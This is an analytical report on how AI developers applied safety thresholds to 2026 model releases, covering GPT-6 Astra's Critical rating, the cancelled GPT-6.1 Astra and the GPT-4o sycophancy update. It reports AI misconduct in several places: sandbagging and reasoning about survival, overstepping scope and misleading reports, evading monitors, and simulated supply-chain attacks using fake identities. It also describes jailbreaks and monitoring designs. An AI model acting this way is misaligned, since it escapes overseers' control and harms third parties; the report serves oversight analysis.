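The survey had other weaknesses, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff who estimated 45% and staff who estimated 1% had to give the same answer. One heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so "0 of 16" was inaccurate.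 METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on evidence from after the release, including its own measurements and months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but it did not have adequate evidence for this when it released the model.

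Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model so that it would not have to rely on a subjective assessment. The promise favoured caution and came before the Opus 4.6 results. Anthropic kept it, though it published the Opus 4.6 report after the model's launch.

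### Biology trials and time pressure

The next biology threshold for Opus 4.6 was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Declaring it crossed would have called for protections stronger than ASL-3. The automated biology tests were largely saturated, and Anthropic relied mostly on experts and on trials with people to rule the threshold out. It wrote that its case for doing so was less clear than it would like.

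In one trial, scientists with doctorates used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning. For Opus 4.6 it lowered that threshold to 1.8, after more analysis and advice from experts, so a model now had to be much more helpful to cause concern. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect this release. An average of three failures would have raised a warning under the old threshold but not under the new one.

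The trial also shows how a schedule can unintentionally affect a result. The scientists using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, so the newer model appeared less helpful. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task, and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain some of the difference.

For another trial, Anthropic registered its criteria in advance. The group using the model had to do significantly better than a group using only the internet, and at least some participants had to succeed fully. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any of its plans likely to succeed. Anthropic could say that the model had not met the standard without having to choose a standard after seeing the results.

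According to the system card, Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle tamper with the tests measuring it. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model, although some of that evidence presumably came from the same software. It warned that teams on compressed timelines might accept code changes they did not fully understand. There is no evidence that this happened with Opus 4.6.

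thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and could not be trusted to get the next major model right.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first model it treated as High in hacking capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks, which test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, carry out a whole attack, and do such work consistently. A model had to pass all three to be considered High, but passing them did not prove that it was. Each earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High and applied the safeguards against misuse.

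This was a cautious reading, given that Irregular, an outside security company, had found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in one of its tests of multi-stage attacks. Altman was less tentative in public and called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards. A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risk and the required safeguards for each threshold. For a model that is High in hacking, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because such a model might get around the company's controls on it. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

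OpenAI said it did not need these protections. In a system card note, it said it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require them only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company said substitute tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks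 for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The framework's text partly supports OpenAI's reading. The table's risk column includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The condition also makes sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long would be poor at sabotage. But the safeguards column contains no such condition. A second table proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models with long-range autonomy that are High in any category. If OpenAI's reading is right, the first table's requirement adds little to this.

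An outside reading from before the dispute also supports the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The critics' reading therefore fits the wording better, though OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible. Even on the critics' reading, the rule restricted use inside OpenAI and did not directly forbid a public release.

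In one system card, OpenAI handled uncertainty about two capabilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in hacking but assumed that it was, and this triggered safeguards that OpenAI had spent months building. It also lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it assumed that the model did not have the capability, so safeguards that were not ready were not required. Yet the card describes the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work.

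OpenAI could have settled the wording earlier. In November 2025, its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card predicted that models would cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". OpenAI then had more than two months to clarify the consequences of crossing it, but published its interpretation on launch day, when it already knew that the interpretation would exempt the new model.

OpenAI was also lenient about weaknesses in the safeguards it did apply. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its filters and found six complete universal jailbreaks. UK AISI developed another in about 10 hours. OpenAI judged the red-teamers' findings "not blocking", because an attacker would still face other layers of protection, and promised to fix them. That judgment may well have been correct, but OpenAI did not say what number or kind of jailbreak would have blocked the release.

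OpenAI promised to make the disputed rule clearer in a future version of the framework, and it was still preparing a new version that August (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The question had become more urgent by then. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a security test, and experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the required protections (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks, then added new monitoring and replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. It found that the new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. Protections of this kind were therefore feasible, at least a few months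 later.

Companies can also exploit doubt about which models a rule covers. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI had fixed the threshold in advance and the result was clear, but it narrowed the rule's scope in a way that allowed the release.

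### Tests that models max out or recognise

When a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test cannot show the limits of the model's ability. A company can build a harder test, assume the model has crossed the threshold, or rely on judgement. OpenAI built a harder test after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and also took the cautious view when it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic used judgement when it called Mythos 5.1's score on influence campaigns inconclusive.

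Some saturated tests could never have blocked a release. Opus 4.6 solved almost every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so the company responded by investing in harder tests and better monitoring.

When a test no longer works as an absolute standard, a company may compare the new model with the previous one instead. Anthropic noted that biologists in one trial did no better with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and that none of the surveyed staff saw a bigger jump in capability than the previous jump. These comparisons are informative if the previous model was safely below the threshold. But a series of small improvements can take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking alarming. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a set of creative biology questions on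 which Opus 4.6 scored 60% and biologists with doctorates had scored 14%. Anthropic could not say what score would be dangerous, so it did not use the questions as strong evidence that the model was below the threshold.

A low score can be just as hard to interpret, because a model may refuse to answer or deliberately underperform. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. This rule errs on the side of caution and doesn't depend on the launch. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions in one biology test, so without the rule it would have looked much less capable than it might be.

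OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which says OpenAI should either overcome it or assume a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on science questions and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. This could not affect the biology rating, since OpenAI already treated the model as High. It could have mattered more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High because the model did about as well as its predecessor, or slightly worse, on two tests. There is no evidence that it sandbagged on those tests, but OpenAI did not publish an upper limit that allowed for the possibility.

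Anthropic repeated some of its alignment evaluations of Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, to check whether it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. If a model behaves worse under this change, its earlier good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. If it behaves the same, that is somewhat reassuring, though the model may still have suspected a test.

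Apollo was stricter than Anthropic and OpenAI about what test results can prove when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the standard for release had been that tests must rule out a risk, Apollo's caveats about Opus 4.6 and Astra would have been a reason to wait for better tests. The companies published the caveats and released the models.

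## Crossing a threshold and releasing with safeguards

A company that accepts that its model has crossed a capability threshold rarely has to cancel the release. Most frameworks allow release if the safeguards are good enough, so near a deadline the debate shifts from what the model can do to how well the safeguards work. That is often harder to settle, because a dangerous-capability evaluation produces a score that can usually be compared with a cutoff, while safeguards have to work against people who have not yet attacked them.

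### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are enough

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first work out how a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each path to harm, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group uses this report when making its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

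OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that malicious users will not cause severe harm. The argument can be that the model resists attempts to misuse it, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Restricting access therefore counts as a safeguard, and a company can usually restrict access much faster than it can train a more robust model.

OpenAI also wants the advisory group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is sensible, but in the week before a launch the least disruptive recommendation is usually one that keeps the release date.

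The framework barely specifies how much better the safeguards must be at Critical than at High. OpenAI uses the phrase "sufficiently minimizing the risk" for both levels, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording sounds like the right requirement for any level of danger. OpenAI had left the Critical standard unwritten in 2025 and had to decide what it was because of GPT-6 Astra.

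### GPT-6 Astra from 6 August to 3 September

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

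OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Whether the framework required it to depends on when the duty to halt began. That duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached that level. A separate passage requires extra safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical, which fits what OpenAI did. Under a strict rule-out standard, though, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August.

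On 18 August OpenAI said that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and was going ahead, while "a significant number" of other workloads were still paused. The company also described a new rule for responding to its monitors, which amounts to a rule-out standard with a time limit. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

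OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

Several pauses took place during this period. Some had begun before the warning, after another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards whatever scores well.

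| Work affected | Stopped | Resumed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in | Case by case | The break-in |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | After the break-in | Two weeks later | To strengthen security, monitoring and alignment training |
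| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | As each workload complied | Possible Critical rating |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | By 18 August | 28 August | Higher standards for training environments |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September | The same |

The two-week pause is weak evidence that the Critical threshold stopped anything. On 18 August OpenAI described it as part of a slowdown prompted by both the break-in and Astra's abilities, but on 1 September OpenAI linked it to the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The pause on Astra work that fell short of the new controls clearly did come from the threshold, but OpenAI didn't give its total length. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's release but didn't give the original date, so outsiders can't calculate how many days of delay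 the threshold caused.

OpenAI first published its standard for Critical hacking safeguards in the 1 September post, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. The August posts had listed particular security and monitoring measures, but not this overall standard. OpenAI may have settled the standard internally weeks earlier, but published it only two days before the launch, along with the finding that Astra met it.

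### The tests behind the decision

The advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision both drew on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of it in the system card, leaving out details that could help attackers. The summary contains many results but not the efficacy thresholds that the safeguards were supposed to reach.

One set of tests measured how often the model refused requests without filters in place. Other AI models wrote prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

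Further layers reduce this. Suppose a filter catches 95% of what gets past the refusals (an invented figure), and the two fail independently. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then about 8% over 20 attempts but 57% over 200, so the risk depends heavily on how soon OpenAI bans the account. The calculation also doesn't hold if one trick fools both layers. OpenAI tries to avoid such shared failures in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its filters.

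OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on the hacking benchmark it used, but a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and said it was still testing them. The searchers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, so they could find these jailbreaks more easily than outsiders could.

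Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how badly it damaged the model's skill. Counting the loss of skill is reasonable because a jailbreak that leaves the model incompetent is not much use. OpenAI listed no jailbreak test of Astra by UK AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in about 10 hours or less.

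The access limits greatly reduced what ordinary users could do. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be used. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI first opened advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. Individual members must verify their identity and turn on extra account security. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests than usual.

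Vetting users does much less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI relied on Astra's better alignment results to address that risk, along with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

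Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It tended to write shorter, less informative reasoning, and when OpenAI told it to commit sabotage secretly, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary of the case for release, lists this decline beside the improvements. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But UK AISI had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether Astra would succeed.

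OpenAI said it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not say what the limit was. If it had given a number, this would be a blocking evaluation.

A Critical rating in biology would have been much harder to handle, because OpenAI was only beginning to prepare safeguards for that level. It had just replaced two of its three tests for Critical biology with three new ones and set preliminary thresholds, partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. A company in a hurry to release a model could set such thresholds too high, but Astra was not especially close to any of them. On the older test OpenAI kept, for example, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. OpenAI also said it had been working on the new tests before it began testing Astra.

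### Two readings of the Astra release

The best evidence that the threshold worked is that OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating and didn't. The Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside company, didn't see Astra successfully attack any fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI's own experts got stronger results. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some security features. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI could have said that one browser and one operating system were not "many".

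The rating also led to paused work, stricter isolation, constant monitoring and a product that sometimes interrupts legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The version that most people can use is far less helpful for attacks than the one OpenAI tested. If a threshold is meant to make a company build protections that it would otherwise have postponed, this one probably succeeded.

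The case against rests mainly on the order of events. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so it never publicly rated Astra Critical while saying that the model could not yet be released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later it was applying the 2025 threshold to Astra almost word for word. OpenAI wrote the missing standard, ran most of the tests and judged the result while it had a finished product awaiting release.

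OpenAI had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with each release since February, so speed alone doesn't show that it wrote the standard to fit the launch. A copy of the Critical standard dated before 7 August, with the level each safeguard had to reach, would largely settle whether it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its protections from research to release, came out on 18 November, too late to show what it required in August.

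The Astra case is therefore good evidence that a written threshold can make a company admit to a dangerous capability and spend heavily on protections. But OpenAI has not said how badly those protections would have had to perform for it to stop the launch, so the case is weak evidence that the threshold could have stopped it.

### Anthropic's choices in 2026

Anthropic restricted its releases several times in 2026, mostly without a rule requiring it. In February, its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, although the policy did not require this.

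In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with filters against misuse. Since the two models were of similar strength, the filters presumably made the general release acceptable. Anthropic's policy committed it to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it had no comparable published threshold for hacking that outsiders could use to check whether the filters were good enough. The decision to release Fable 5 was therefore as much a matter of judgement as the decision to hold Mythos Preview back.

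Axios observed that by August the two companies seemed to have swapped their usual positions. OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

This pause was voluntary too, because meeting the threshold for automated research earlier that month had not obliged Anthropic to stop. It also concerned a different danger, AI systems speeding up AI research inside the company, which misuse filters do little to control. The immediate commercial cost may have been modest, because Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.2 and did not withdraw existing models as part of the pause.

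OpenAI had the stricter written rule, yet the general public waited longer for a model of Mythos Preview's class than for Astra after OpenAI's warning. The comparison is rough because the models and the state of their safeguards differed, but it suggests that a company's willingness to wait matters at least as much as its written policy. Discretion let Anthropic respond to a danger for which it had no threshold. It also lets Anthropic decide for itself when the filters have improved enough, and an employee who thinks a pause is ending too early has no written requirement to cite.

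### What staged release does to a deadline

Staged release makes it easier to be cautious. Suppose a company has a launch event on Thursday and its misuse filter needs three more weeks. If it must release the model to everyone or nobody, it has to either miss the date or launch with a weak filter. With a staged release, it can hold the event, give the model to a few dozen vetted security firms, and open it to the public once the filter passes its tests. Safety staff are much more likely to win an argument for a three-week restriction than for a cancelled launch. Defenders also get time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

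The same arrangement can turn a block into a partial launch. In the example, an unfinished filter should have stopped the release, but the company has now announced the product and customers are asking for it. The next decision, whether to add more users, looks like a small step. After several such steps, the model may be available to everyone without the company ever deciding that the original problem was solved.

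Access to Astra widened quickly after the limited first stage. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported the 5 November launch of a version of Astra for vulnerability research. There is no evidence that OpenAI skipped a required check at any of these steps. Under its framework, a significant change in how people can use a model counts as a new deployment if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply, and the advisory group settles unclear cases.

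A short first stage limited to vetted organisations also provides almost no evidence of how the safeguards will perform against malicious users. These organisations can reveal that the model is unreliable or that a monitor interrupts too much work, but they have little reason to attack the filters. The stage is more informative if the company pays some early users to attack the safeguards and decides beforehand which findings would prevent wider access.

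Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted and later released a different model to the public with filters, so a restricted stage does not always lead to general release of the same model. OpenAI also used stages inside the company, with blocking alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before most staff could use Astra as a coding agent. Internal stages matter because a model that acts without permission can do damage before any customer has access to it.

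Restricted access has since become common. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also put their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access tiers. This eases some of the pressure from competitors, because a customer turned away by one company can't easily get the same abilities from another. It also lets each company launch a product on time while the full version is still restricted.

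## Alignment results and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Restricted access does not help with a model that oversteps its permissions while working for an honest customer. Companies have mostly released such models and described the faults in their system cards. The best-known exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 because of its behavior.

### Why alignment results seldom stop a release

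Few companies have published an alignment score that would block a launch. xAI published a limit on lying, then a week later released a model that exceeded it. OpenAI requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use but has not published what score would fail.

A sensible limit on the failure rate is hard to choose, because the rate depends on how hard the test is as well as on the model. OpenAI picks test situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one test, an office task begins just after the model has run into a barrier, such as an access error or a content policy. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, according to OpenAI's system card. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks with the same model, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them. A limit of 1% would have blocked Astra on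 the office test but passed it on the replayed tasks. The faults also differ in seriousness, because the barriers in the office test are mostly low-stakes.

The tests change quickly too. OpenAI built several of Astra's alignment evaluations after it finished training the model, partly to check that good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations. By 22 September, less than three weeks after the launch, it had updated some of them and published new scores for Astra. A limit set for one version of a test may mean little once the test is updated.

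Stricter behaviour can also make a model less useful. For example, an agent that a customer has asked to update some records may get an access error. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and say so, but if it opened the wrong login page, it should find the right one. An agent that always stops is safe but often useless. Persisting every time would get more work done but also break more rules. A company can block help with biological weapons with little effect on ordinary customers, but nearly everyone who pays for an agent wants it to persist.

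Better training can ease this conflict. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. Astra, the more capable worker, did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. But better training takes time. The conflict is sharpest close to a launch, when a company can probably do little more than shift the balance between caution and persistence.

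### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI publicly distinguished blocking tests from tracking tests in response to a failed update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of customer feedback and ChatGPT's memory of each user. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

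Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test for it.

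OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch, citing the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the update was clearly flawed. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

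The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which are also among the main measures in its A/B tests. If flattery earns more of these ratings, it raises both the training reward and the test score, so the fault looks like an improvement. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their judgment less weight than the quantitative results.

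OpenAI's account doesn't mention a launch date or a competitor. The update was one of a series to the model's personality and helpfulness, and the company expected its effects to be fairly subtle. Shipping seems to have been the default, so the testers would have needed a strong case to stop it, and they had only an impression. A deadline strengthens that default, but a company can evidently override an alignment warning without a deadline.

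OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let warnings like these from testers block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In April it had decided the opposite. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to block a launch.

### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

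OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI based the alignment claim largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did far better in most of them, but much worse in a test by UK AISI.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked forbidden systems planted near a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
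| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office work, without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Made unsanctioned attacks in UK AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI created the planted systems listed in the table. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and hid a second copy of each answer in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked those systems in more than half the runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 48%, perhaps because it used a different setting. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

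UK AISI's figures come from hacking exercises in which internet access appeared accidental, earlier attempts had failed, and the model could attack outsiders to get what it needed. Other AI models simulated those outsiders, so no real system was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a range of attacks, including supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. In some runs, Astra created fake identities and contributed useful code to an open-source project to build trust before submitting malicious code. Astra's overall rate was 29.2%, more than four times Sol's. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the 29.2% figure.

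Both tests measure whether a model stuck on a hacking problem will go beyond its permitted targets, but they rank the two models in opposite order. If OpenAI had required Astra to stay within its authorisation at least as well as Sol, Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on UK AISI's.

UK AISI ran its simulations with Astra's hacking filters off, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. The filters might well have blocked many of the attacks in real use, but their absence does not explain why the tests disagree, because OpenAI also ran its ExploitGym test without production safeguards.

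The disagreement could come from the simulation itself. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the environment as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. UK AISI was still investigating, and pointed out that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. The task's wording also matters, since Astra almost never attacked outsiders when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. The system card already contained those earlier results.

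OpenAI therefore knew about this behaviour when it released Astra. It published the finding, and the finding did not block the launch.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day UK AISI published its simulations, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar, summarising the report, wrote that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the new model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

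OpenAI confirmed the cancellation that evening. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described the decision as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness", according to Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*. By laziness, Jain meant giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports Jain saying that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for each of these faults.

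This is the clearest public case of alignment results stopping a major launch. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode, since the company blocked a model for its behaviour even though it had improved in a way customers would have noticed.

OpenAI published no figures, so Jain's statement could describe a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 4% or from 3% to 30%. Outsiders also don't know how many runs OpenAI did, or whether it wrote down the bar before it saw the results. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying within "scope and authorisation". He thought such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and wanted independent oversight of them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University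 of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Why OpenAI may have cancelled the launch

The test results are the simplest explanation for the cancellation. An executive described specific faults on the record, and OpenAI dropped a new flagship model shortly before its developer conference, where it would normally have had something to present. The company probably would not have done so if the model's tests had gone well.

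The cancellation also did unusually little harm to OpenAI's business. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and OpenAI had launched two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Customers could still buy OpenAI's best model. Jain said other new models that met the bar were coming soon, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on updates to those two models, followed on 7 October. Acting on the same test result would have done much more harm in December 2025, when OpenAI was trying to respond to Gemini 3.

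Customers would also have disliked these faults, because a business that gives an agent access to its email and accounts does not want it to exceed its permissions and then give a misleading report. There were therefore some commercial reasons to cancel the release as well as safety reasons. The commercial reasons would be weaker for a dangerous skill that most customers would never notice. However, customers would have liked the model's lack of "laziness", which was a commercial reason to release it.

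OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in the week before the cancellation it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, were due to meet AI executives the day after the news came out. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. If OpenAI had launched a model that it knew was worse at staying within its authorisation, and the model had then broken into something, the decision would have been almost impossible to defend.

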